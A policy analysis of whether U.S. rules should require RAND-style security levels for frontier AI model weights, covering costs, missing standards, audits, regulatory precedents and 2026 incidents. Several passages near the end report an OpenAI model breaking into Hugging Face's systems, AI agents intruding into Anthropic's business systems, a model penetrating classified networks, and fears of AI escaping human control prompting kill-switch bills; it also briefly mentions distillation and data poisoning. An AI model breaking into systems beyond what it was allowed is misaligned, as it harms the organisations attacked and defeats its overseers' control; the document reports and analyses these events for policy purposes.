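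Open-source developers have a more immediate problem. If a rule required SL3 for every model above a certain capability, nobody could legally publish such a model, because published weights cannot meet any level. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should come with free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

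Congress could avoid the conflict by exempting open models, as the diffusion rule did. But a company that found SL4 too expensive could then escape the requirement by publishing its model's weights, which would make them available to the foreign intelligence services SL4 is meant to stop.

### The cost in time, money and people

There are few public estimates of what the high levels would cost, and RAND did not publish an overall figure for how much they would slow research. Rough calculations can still show which burdens would matter most.

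The cost of secure buildings is probably not the main problem for a large developer. If secure space costs $1,000 per square foot, which is only a guess, a 50,000-square-foot floor would cost $50 million, a quarter of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A small company could not easily pay that, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market.

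Delays are harder to solve with money. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the isolated facilities for their top level can take years to complete because they need specialized construction, accreditation and possibly coordination with the government. A Top Secret clearance has often taken more than six months. A developer that had to wait for one before a new researcher could start on protected work might release a model or two in the meantime.

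The effect on foreign staff depends heavily on which rule applies. Developers generally don't publish their researchers' nationalities, so this example uses invented numbers. If a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 have work visas, 150 are permanent residents and 600 are citizens, a deemed-export rule would affect up to 250 people, all of them visa holders. A clearance requirement would exclude almost all of the 400 noncitizens. Figures for "foreign-born" researchers would overstate both effects, because many immigrants have become citizens.

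The company could reduce the damage by requiring clearances only for people with special access to the weights, who would number at most 170 under the limits that begin at SL3. The company would have enough citizens to fill those positions, but they might not be the best people for the work. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026) proposes vetting people according to risk, so that developers can keep recruiting the world's best researchers. The SL3 and SL4 benchmarks would allow this, since they call for screening but do not exclude anyone for their nationality.

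SL4 could also restrict the commercial service. RAND suggests, as an example, that the data leaving a protected system in a year should not exceed 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is about 270 megabytes a day, or roughly 45 million words of plain text. A service with tens of millions of daily users would need many protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights, which would give attackers more targets. RAND acknowledges that setting the right limit needs more research.

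### Would slower research be worth it?

Critics of the high levels argue that the United States could lose its lead over China if research slows. Whether that risk outweighs the benefit of the added security depends on how much research would slow and how likely theft is without it.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and SL4 slows its research by 10 percent. Both numbers are guesses. The developer would lose about 1.2 months of its lead each year to the slowdown, while a theft could erase up to six months at once. On average, SL4 would preserve more of the lead than the slowdown erased only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If the slowdown were only 2 percent, the threshold would be about four points.

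This very simple calculation treats a stolen model as worth the whole lead, although the thieves would not get the team that can build the next one. It also ignores the harm criminals or terrorists could do with a copy. But it shows why people who agree about Chinese espionage can still disagree about SL4.

RAND argues that secure interfaces can greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity, because they let researchers do much of their work without being able to copy the weights. But the experts it consulted disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought these would hardly affect legitimate work, while others expected severe harm.

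In the 2025 workshop and interviews behind the scale for research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split. People with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted it was worth the cost. The two sides disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company, but generally not about whether strict security was needed or expensive.

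The lower levels leave much less room for dispute. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish such information. If she is right, developers have come close to SL3 voluntarily, without clearances or secrecy laws.

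### The investors' version of the fear

The best-known warning about classification came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fortune reported in July 2024 that he and his partner Ben Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump, partly because of Biden's AI policy. Andreessen said they had objected to the White House that regulating AI could mean restricting mathematics. By his account, the White House replied that it had "classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and could do it again.

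Andreessen described this as verbatim, but he gave a milder version in a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, in which he recalled the officials saying they would classify mathematics or AI "if we need to". TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings with the administration. The exact words are uncertain, though an official may well have made some comparison with nuclear physics.

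The comparison is partly right. The restricted data doctrine does cover private research, but it applies to weapons and nuclear material, not physics in general, and the government later declassified much of its reactor research. More importantly, Andreessen was talking about secrecy for ideas, not rules for storing weights. A developer could meet SL3 and still publish all of its work on linear algebra.

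Andreessen's view of weight security is also more complicated than this warning suggests. In March, Fortune (2024) covered an online argument about how easily foreign spies could steal from AI companies. Andreessen had raised the issue, but he clarified that he did not want the government to intervene and was arguing that OpenAI's closed approach was foolish. Someone who prefers open models has little reason to support any security level for weights, whether or not it resembles classification.

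The fear may still have influenced policy indirectly, because it gave investors who believed Andreessen a reason to support Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order and did so. But Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains the "final straw", so AI was one of several grievances.

### Did officials share the fear?

The closest thing to an official endorsement came in early 2026 from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Andreessen had claimed that Biden officials wanted two or three large AI companies in a "government cocoon", and Sacks responded "True", according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He was agreeing with a complaint about government control and protected monopolies. He did not say that the administration had rejected security levels for weights because they would resemble classification.

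The Trump administration didn't mention a fear of classification-like rules in its other stated reasons either. Officials complained about burdens on innovation in general, and the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC over cost and bureaucracy. The claim that officials had this fear is therefore an inference from what investors said and who had access to the White House.

The administration's conduct is evidence against the view that officials strongly opposed restrictions on foreign staff on principle. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, a harsher restriction on foreign staff than anything explicit in SL4. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities. Officials with a strong objection on principle would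 probably have looked for another remedy first.

The administration also chose a classified test for its voluntary review of new models. Techdirt noted that the secrecy left small companies and outside researchers uninformed, and that critics expected it to favor large developers. Andreessen had accused Biden's officials of planning something similar, although in this case the government's test is secret rather than the companies' research.

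In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the government to issue security clearances faster, because cleared staff can receive intelligence about people trying to steal from the companies. Mitch and colleagues list wider access to the government's vetting programs as a form of help that companies could accept voluntarily. A company can want clearances for some of its security staff and still object strongly to a rule requiring them for every researcher.

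If Biden administration officials really told Andreessen they were willing to classify parts of AI research, then the resemblance between high security levels and classification evidently did not deter them. There must be a different explanation for why they did not propose security levels.

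## Technical studies and interviews: whether the levels were ready for law

Officials may have kept the security levels out of federal rules because the levels weren't ready. This explains the lack of SL4 and SL5 rules fairly well. Several SL4 measures had no technical standard, the first draft standard for SL5 appeared only in March 2026, and nobody can fully test a system against the attackers those levels are meant to stop. But it only partly explains the lack of an SL3 rule, and hardly explains the lack of an SL2 rule. Officials could also have doubted that protecting weights would help much when rivals can download or imitate models that are nearly as good.

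### RAND's interviews and the missing standards

Between January and March 2025, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community, using RAND's levels as a reference. They asked people in industry which levels their companies had reached, which measures were hardest to implement, and whether security got in the way of using the models. They asked officials whether they knew the levels and how the government could help companies adopt them.

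The sample included relatively few current employees of AI companies, who would know most about these difficulties. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office and its policy was still unclear. The interviews are therefore evidence that problems exist, but not of how common they are.

Interviewees complained that the government's threat information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert said the government shared too much technical detail that companies could often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Poor threat information is an obstacle to attacker-calibrated levels because a developer can't sensibly choose between SL3 and SL4 without knowing how hard foreign states are trying to steal its models. Intelligence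 agencies know far more about that than developers do.

Mitch and colleagues also compared the 126 measures in SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including NIST's main catalog of security controls, and found that several had no explicit standard. The table lists some of these measures and the level at which each first appears in RAND's benchmarks.

| Measure without an explicit standard | First appears at |
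|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which makes a model harder to manipulate | SL2 |
| Limits on how fast data can leave the system | SL3 in software, SL4 in hardware |
| Confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them | SL4 |
| Detection of signs of an attack in the model's outputs | SL4 |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 |
| Four independent layers of security | SL4 |

Most of these gaps are at SL4, but limits on outgoing data matter a great deal at SL3 too. Mitch and colleagues wanted pilot programs to test them. They also noted that nobody had yet used confidential computing at the scale of frontier training, where a single data center may soon contain millions of chips.

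Regulators can write a rule without an existing standard, though it is harder. BIS included a limit on outgoing data in the diffusion rule in January 2025, the month the interviews began. The limit was much looser than RAND's example, but a regulator could have started there and tightened it as companies gained experience. Mitch and colleagues recognized the danger that a standard written too quickly may lock in one method before anyone knows which works best.

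*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank FAI, similarly found that the most common security standards were not designed for training AI. For example, developers regularly save checkpoints during training so they can recover from failures. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't sufficiently cover how to protect it. Developers therefore either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or improvise controls that they have no proven way to assess.

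IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, also reports that no standard exists specifically for AI data centers. It recommends writing one in phases, starting with current best practices. This is a good argument against waiting for the whole scale to be ready, because officials could have based the first phase on what careful companies were already doing.

### The draft standard for SL5

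Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

The version updated in June 2026 has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that many high-security organizations already use. The catalog often leaves details for each organization to decide. For example, one control calls for vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area.

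This format is much closer to law than RAND's benchmarks were. An auditor who knows the NIST catalog can see exactly what SL5 adds, and a regulator could adopt the overlay by reference.

The 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare, mainly for buildings, hardware and staff. Later versions will add the rest, building on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it.

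Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they don't know:

- **Staff:** They are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, or whether it would need the government's help or new legal powers.
- **Incoming data:** Developers need outside data, which an attacker could poison. The draft calls for isolating and screening it, but no current method reliably detects such tampering by a skilled attacker.
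- **Links between sites:** Even several layers of encryption may not protect long-distance connections from a state. If they don't, developers would have to move large amounts of protected data between sites on physical media.
- **Chips:** Commercial AI chips lack some of the protections that SL5 needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, partly depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and manufacturers generally don't design against physical attacks.

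NIST notes that Microsoft already connects data centers in different places to train a model together almost in real time. If the links between sites aren't secure enough, this kind of training may be impossible under SL5, which could be very expensive.

The draft also lets the developer decide which of its models need SL5 and its own security chief approve the buildings. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard, but a regulator would have to take over both decisions or give them to someone independent.

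RAND's design for highly secure facilities that run finished models, published in August 2026, is more advanced because it relies on proven technology. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But such a facility would not protect the site where the developer trained the model, so a thief could steal the weights from there instead.

Comer and Young (2026) concluded from a design exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside", and favored custom, special-purpose facilities. If they are right, a developer can't reach SL5 by gradually adding controls from a checklist to an ordinary data center, and a law would have to influence what companies build years before it could require them to comply.

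### The proposal for a national sprint

Nevo proposes that the government start that early work with a two- to three-year program led by the National Security Council and the White House science office.

| Area | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Share methods for auditing code; develop tools that rewrite software safely or prove it correct | NSA, CISA, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
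| Hardware | Fund chips that resist tampering; map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, BIS |
| Staff | Develop screening for people with sensitive access, possibly with changes to employment law | CISA, the Pentagon's vetting agency |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, build small pilots that run models, then build full-scale sites | CAISI, Pentagon, Energy Department |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise; gather intelligence on threats to them | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

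The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Nevo argues that this is unlikely without government support, and that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

Nevo, the scale's leading author, aims for "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools for SL5 ready without having to use them all immediately. The government could later require them, pay companies to adopt them or leave the choice to industry. Nevo's proposal to develop the tools before deciding whether to require SL5 is strong evidence that SL5 was not ready for law.

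But Nevo does not think companies will do enough on their own, because outsiders would be harmed and companies face competitive pressure. Both arguments also apply to SL3, which wouldn't require the government to invent new chips or construct special buildings first.

### What an audit can't prove

A developer that has implemented every control on the SL4 list can pass an audit, but a foreign intelligence service may still get in through a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. The checks can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite the payment card industry, where some scanning tools missed known flaws and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. NIST shares the Pentagon's worry that audits assess security only at a single point in time, and notes that AI systems change constantly.

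If a developer has never detected a theft, that also proves little about its security, because its detection may be poor. RAND pointed out that the most advanced attackers usually stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

The number of attempts also matters. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, but the leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. In a hypothetical case where each operation against a developer had a 5 percent chance of success, the developer would very probably stop any particular one. Over 20 independent attempts, however, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A system could therefore fit the definition of SL4 and still have its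 weights stolen. The definitions don't specify an acceptable chance of theft, so a legislator would need to choose one.

Mitch and colleagues suggest using government teams for realistic test attacks. Some of these teams have classified information about how Chinese and Russian hackers work, and they can also spend longer on a test. CISA's team once spent about eight months on a federal agency's network, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo wants the government's quarterly exercises to include physical break-ins, previously unknown software flaws and real employees' credentials, followed by mandatory fixes.

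One practical obstacle is that government teams are short of staff, and CISA's lost people in early 2025. Another is that developers may not want officials inside their networks, partly because any weaknesses found could lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the attack and learn from it as it happens.

It is much easier to show by testing that a system is weak than to certify that it is strong. A system that one in five attacks would breach would still survive four quarterly exercises about 41 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack has less than a 5 percent chance of success, testers would have to fail 59 times in a row, which would take almost 15 years at four exercises a year. Most of the benefit of testing would therefore come from fixing the weaknesses that testers find.

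Security is also much easier to verify at the lower levels. A good testing team can come close to matching an OC3 operation, so a developer could show fairly directly whether it stops the attackers SL3 is meant for. A comparable test of SL5 would require hiring 1,000 specialists for several years, which nobody is going to do. The difficulty of proving security is therefore a good reason to hesitate over a rule meant to guarantee protection from states, but a much weaker reason to reject an SL3 requirement.

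### Whether protecting the weights is worth it

Some doubts about the levels would remain even if every measure had a standard and a reliable test. Most basically, an official could reasonably ask why a company should guard a model as strictly as a state secret if another company may publish a similar one. The federal government supports the free release of many models. NTIA's *Recommendations*, published in 2024 by the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and the AI Action Plan of 2025 also supported open models.

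The two policies are compatible if the guarded model is stronger than anything available openly. NTIA left open the possibility of future restrictions and wanted the government to monitor the "policymaking runway", the time between when a new ability appears in the leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. Officials could use that time to study the risks and prepare. A thief who published a stolen frontier model would eliminate that time and take the release decision away from the developer and the government.

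A stolen model may also soon lose much of its value, because the best Chinese open models are only some months behind the leading American ones. This is a strong objection to expensive protection for older models, but a weaker one for the newest, because a few months' lead can matter a great deal in hacking or weapons research. A rule could meet the objection by letting the requirements lapse once open models catch up, much as BIS's export control would have exempted closed models no more advanced than the best open ones.

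Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The NIST draft describes distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a smaller, cheaper model that behaves similarly. Anthropic has reported such attacks. Armed guards and isolated networks don't prevent them, because attackers can use the ordinary paid service.

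RAND included distillation among its 38 routes to the weights, and its SL3 benchmark limits how many questions a user can ask with the same credentials. However, most of the experts RAND consulted were very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. If distillation turns out to be cheap and effective, strict physical security for a publicly available model will be much less useful than RAND assumed.

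All three objections are weakest for developers' strongest unreleased models. Outsiders can't download such a model, no open model matches it yet, and nobody outside the company can send it questions. The leading developers have such models now, and Thiergart and colleagues expect them to become more important. They see SL5 as mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model may be worth more for speeding up that research than for serving customers. A thief could use that model to build better ones, so stealing it could be worth far more than a few months' lead.

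This suggests a narrower rule than one covering every frontier model. The government could require strong protection from the time a developer trains a model more capable than any open one until open models catch up. But the developer would have to be ready before training finished, because it can't build a secure data center in the few weeks between discovering what a model can do and releasing it.

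### Which levels were ready

An SL2 rule faced no serious technical obstacle, because the level consists mostly of established practices. According to RAND's 2026 report on research know-how, most frontier developers might already follow the measures at the lower levels. Even so, a modest rule would have let the government check the companies' security and deal with any that fell behind.

SL3 was partly ready. It relies on existing standards such as NIST SP 800-171, and a good testing team can imitate the attackers it is meant to stop, but the limits on outgoing data and some of the interfaces to the weights still needed work. That work had reached the government by the summer of 2026. The agenda for the July workshop on data centers, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard", with others on the SL5 overlay and CAISI's own framework. The gaps in SL3 reasonably explain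 why there was no detailed SL3 rule in 2024, but they don't explain well why no one was instructed to write one.

The explanation that the levels were not ready for law is strong for SL4 and SL5. The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about what the strongest attackers could do than about weaker ones, several of the SL4 measures had no standard, and the people drafting the SL5 standard are aiming for 2028 or 2029. A law mandating SL5 in 2026 would have required developers to solve research problems by a deadline.

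The government is partly responsible for the delay, though, because the White House didn't ask for standards for high-security data centers until July 2025. The first draft from NIST and CAISI covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to other work. It calls the framework for the whole data center "an ongoing effort". If Biden had asked for such standards in the autumn of 2024, they might have been about nine months further along. Congress could also act without finished standards, as it did in Section 1513 by telling the Pentagon to write the requirements.

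## Regulatory histories and incident records: what could trigger a change

In other dangerous industries, how soon binding security rules followed a disaster depended mostly on whether an agency already had the power to write them. Pipeline operators got their first orders within three weeks of the incident that prompted them, while chemical plants had no federal security rules until more than five years after September 11. In the United States, no agency has clear power over how developers store model weights, so even a confirmed theft might not quickly lead to binding security levels. The AI incidents that most alarmed Congress in 2026 involved models breaking into other organizations' computers rather than the theft of weights.

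### RAND's comparison of existing regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied how regulators and industry groups get private companies to spend more on security than they otherwise would. They compared the security regimes for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other defense contracts, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Their text counts seven regimes, but their overview lists these eight. They chose regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether companies could opt out.

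They found three reasons for creating such regimes: to protect a shared system from its weakest member, such as a power company whose failure could black out its neighbors; to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders; and to protect sensitive data. The first two reasons fit frontier AI fairly well.

Experience in health care and defense weighs against relying on self-assessment. When the federal health department began auditing health care organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019 Pentagon auditors found that some contractors lacked multifactor authentication, even though they had attested to meeting the security rules. In 2026 the Pentagon returned to self-assessment when it suspended part of CMMC.

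But this evidence concerns compliance, not how well the rules stop attackers. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security results to say which approach works best. They also warned that some features of these regimes may be political compromises rather than deliberate design choices.

They used the comparison to sketch four options for AI. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Option | Who would run it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
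|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues did not recommend any one of these. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how much danger officials believe AI poses and whether market incentives are enough.

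The mandatory option comes closest to a graded, attacker-calibrated rule. Developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations would have to follow fixed controls at roughly SL3. They would also have to achieve certain results at SL3 to SL4, such as keeping sophisticated state hackers away from the weights, but could choose how. Government teams would test their defenses. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach that cap in about 11 weeks.

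The design still needs work because its lowest tier has no minimum amount of computation. Read literally, it could require a graduate student to register a small model.

### How long four industries waited

The table shows how long it took to get new binding rules after the event that did most to prompt them.

| Industry | Event | Did an agency already have the power? | New binding rules | Wait |
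|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | Yes | May 2021 | 3 weeks |
| Nuclear plants | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Yes | February 2002 | 5 months |
| Power grid | Blackout, August 2003 | No | June 2007 for reliability, January 2008 for cybersecurity | About 4 years |
| Chemical plants | September 11 attacks, 2001 | No | April 2007 | 5 years and 7 months |

The pipeline case shows that legal power alone doesn't produce rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been able to regulate pipeline security since 2001, but it relied on voluntary guidelines until criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware. The company shut its pipeline for five days, and gas stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. TSA then ordered operators to report attacks and review their defenses, and in July 2021 to adopt specific protections. Operators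 complained that the orders were too rigid, so the agency rewrote them a year later to focus on results. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

Nuclear plant regulation is the best precedent for attacker-calibrated security. Since the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their skills and weapons. The commission keeps the details secret. It tightened security by order after September 11, and at least every three years a trained team stages a mock attack on each plant. This approach is very close to the logic of RAND's scale, and it shows that a regulator can enforce such a standard.

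However, a 1967 rule exempts nuclear operators from protecting their plants against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because national defense is the government's job. When the commission updated the design basis threat in 2007, it also limited the threat to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. If Congress applied the same principle to AI, it would probably require developers to meet SL3 and make the government provide or pay for protection against foreign intelligence services, at SL4 and SL5.

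Reliability standards for power companies were voluntary for decades. After a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people, the industry created an organization, now called NERC, to write them. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC asked Congress for stronger legal authority. In 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people, Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission make the standards mandatory. A physical security standard came much faster. Gunfire damaged a California substation in April 2013, and the commission ordered a standard 11 months later and approved one eight months after that.

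Chemical plants waited longest for federal security rules, despite the number of people nearby (Mitch and colleagues cite a figure of more than 89 million living or working within two miles of the sites). Congress argued about the subject for five years, then added a short provision to a spending law in October 2006. The provision gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) temporary authority and six months to write a rule. DHS met that deadline, so most of the delay was in Congress. The provision also barred DHS from requiring any particular security measure, so DHS wrote 18 standards that described results, such as deterring theft, and sorted the riskiest plants into four tiers.

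The chemical program lapsed on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The government still could not enforce the rules when Mitch and colleagues published their report in 2025. A graded security program can therefore end despite overwhelming support if its authorization is temporary and no recent disaster makes renewal urgent. Supporters of an AI rule should probably avoid a temporary authorization, even if it is easier to pass.

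Four cases can't prove that legal authority explains the difference in speed. Chemical plants are more varied than nuclear plants, and the chemical industry had many allies in Congress, which could also explain it. Still, the pattern fits what happened within each industry. The electricity regulator, for example, moved much faster once it had the power to act. An event in one industry can also lead Congress or an agency to regulate another. The September 11 attacks led to new security rules for chemical plants and reactors, although the hijackers attacked neither.

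### Disasters that did not lead to rules

All of these cases come from industries that ended up with rules, which makes it look as if disasters usually lead to regulation. A study that started with serious security failures and counted how many led to rules would be much better evidence.

Some well-known security failures did not trigger a change in regulation. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress held hearings but did not pass a general data security law in response.

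Water utilities are a closer match for AI because the regulator lacked clear authority. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used an existing power over states' routine inspections of water systems to tell states to check cybersecurity during them. Three states and two water associations challenged the requirement, an appeals court put it on hold, and EPA withdrew it in October. The following month, hackers linked to Iran broke into equipment at a Pennsylvania water utility. EPA responded with warnings and advice instead of reviving the requirement.

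An agency that used an old law to impose SL3 on developers could have the same experience. But the argument about cost would be weaker for frontier developers, which are few and rich, than for the country's tens of thousands of water systems, many of which are too small to employ a security specialist.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software, given up, and then reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems.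 It also said that its model weights were safe and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

Both companies had an interest in how the incident was perceived. Investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion a few months after its founding, and it sells security work to at least three federal agencies. Anthropic wants customers to believe its models are safe. If Anthropic's account is right, the incident is mild evidence that separating weights from ordinary office systems works, which is one of the main ideas behind SL3. But the operation lasted only 12 hours, and a foreign intelligence service could have used the stolen messages to plan its next step.

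The intrusion also raises a problem for RAND's scale, which grades attackers partly by their staff and time. If AI agents can do in hours what took a skilled professional weeks, a small gang could become as dangerous as a much larger one. A rule that copied RAND's figures would need regular updates, although the budget limits might stay accurate longer than the staffing figures.

The second October incident involved an insider. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, on October 9. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication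 that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

The case shows that insider threats at frontier developers are a practical concern. But SL3 would have done little to prevent it, because a person can record a conversation without access to the weights. The most relevant measures are in RAND's separate scale for research know-how. Officials might also have concluded from the engineer's nationality that developers should employ fewer foreigners, which RAND's SL3 and SL4 do not require.

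Apart from the one or two leaks that RAND counted in its 2024 report, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, although a theft could easily have stayed secret.

The strongest public argument for guarding weights came from a test, agreed to by the government, in which Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. A US official confirmed the finding in June, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of the systems within hours. Someone who stole the weights would presumably get that ability without Anthropic's restrictions. The security experts who asked Commerce to lift the department's own restrictions argued that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at such tasks, which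 weakens the case for treating one model differently but not for protecting frontier models in general.

### Why these events did not lead to weight rules

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators from both parties quickly questioned OpenAI about the breach. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes their worry as AI programs escaping human control, which is a different danger from the theft of model weights.

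The bills that followed addressed that worry. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that DHS could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

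A kill switch works only on copies that the developer controls, which is a good reason to protect weights. If a thief had already copied the model, the stolen copy would keep running after the government ordered the company to shut the model down. Supporters of the House bill could reasonably add a storage requirement for that reason alone.

The incidents that did involve espionage caused no harm that voters could see, whereas the Colonial attack left drivers without fuel and the 2003 blackout stopped elevators and subway trains. When Cathedral's agents read Anthropic's salary data, nobody outside the company was noticeably affected. Tangermann reports that an unnamed Trump official was alarmed that "a bunch of kids" had managed it and thought China might not be far behind, but alarm inside the government creates much less pressure for change than a fuel shortage does.

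Even a documented theft might lead only to advice. Anthropic has already reported that others copy its models' abilities through distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have NIST develop guidance against the practice. Lawmakers may be more cautious about distillation because it is harder to define than stealing a file, but the bill suggests that guidance is their first response to the theft of American AI.

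### Routes to a rule

A binding requirement could still come about in several ways, and some of them don't depend on Congress.

| Route | What would have to happen | Who would act | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft | The government publicly blames a state or gang for stealing a leading model | Commerce Department first, then Congress | An order on weight storage that covers more than one developer |
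| State law | A state decides which attackers a developer must stop | State officials and courts | Guidance or a lawsuit that refers to SL2 or SL3 |
| EU code of practice | European officials reject a developer's security goal as too weak | European Commission | A request for information about weight security |
| White House Accord | The companies write weights into their shared standards, and the government later adopts them | The six companies, then an agency or Congress | Weight security in the standards due by January 31, 2027 |
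| Insurance | Developers become liable for harm done with stolen models | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Policies that require an outside SL3 assessment |
| Procurement | The Pentagon finishes its Section 1513 framework | Pentagon | A proposed contract clause |

If a theft of model weights were confirmed, the Commerce Department would probably act first, because it has already shown that it can restrict a developer within days. But its export powers don't clearly cover how weights are stored inside the United States. A general rule would need Congress, and judging by the grid and chemical cases, that could take four years or more. It could happen much sooner if Congress had already given an agency broad authority, so a bill on a different AI danger could matter more than one on theft.

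Senate negotiators discussed that kind of authority in September 2026. Their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Regulators or courts could interpret a duty of care to include protecting weights. The duty would be vague at first, like a duty of reasonable security, but an agency or a court could quickly make it more specific after a theft.

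A more detailed proposal would create something like the danger scale that RAND left out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards. The proposal is modeled on the government's categories for nuclear hazards and dangerous pathogens. The deadline is ambitious but possible, since DHS wrote the chemical rule in the same time. The hazards would be weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Theft is not a separate category, so the agencies would have to treat weight security as a safeguard against those three.

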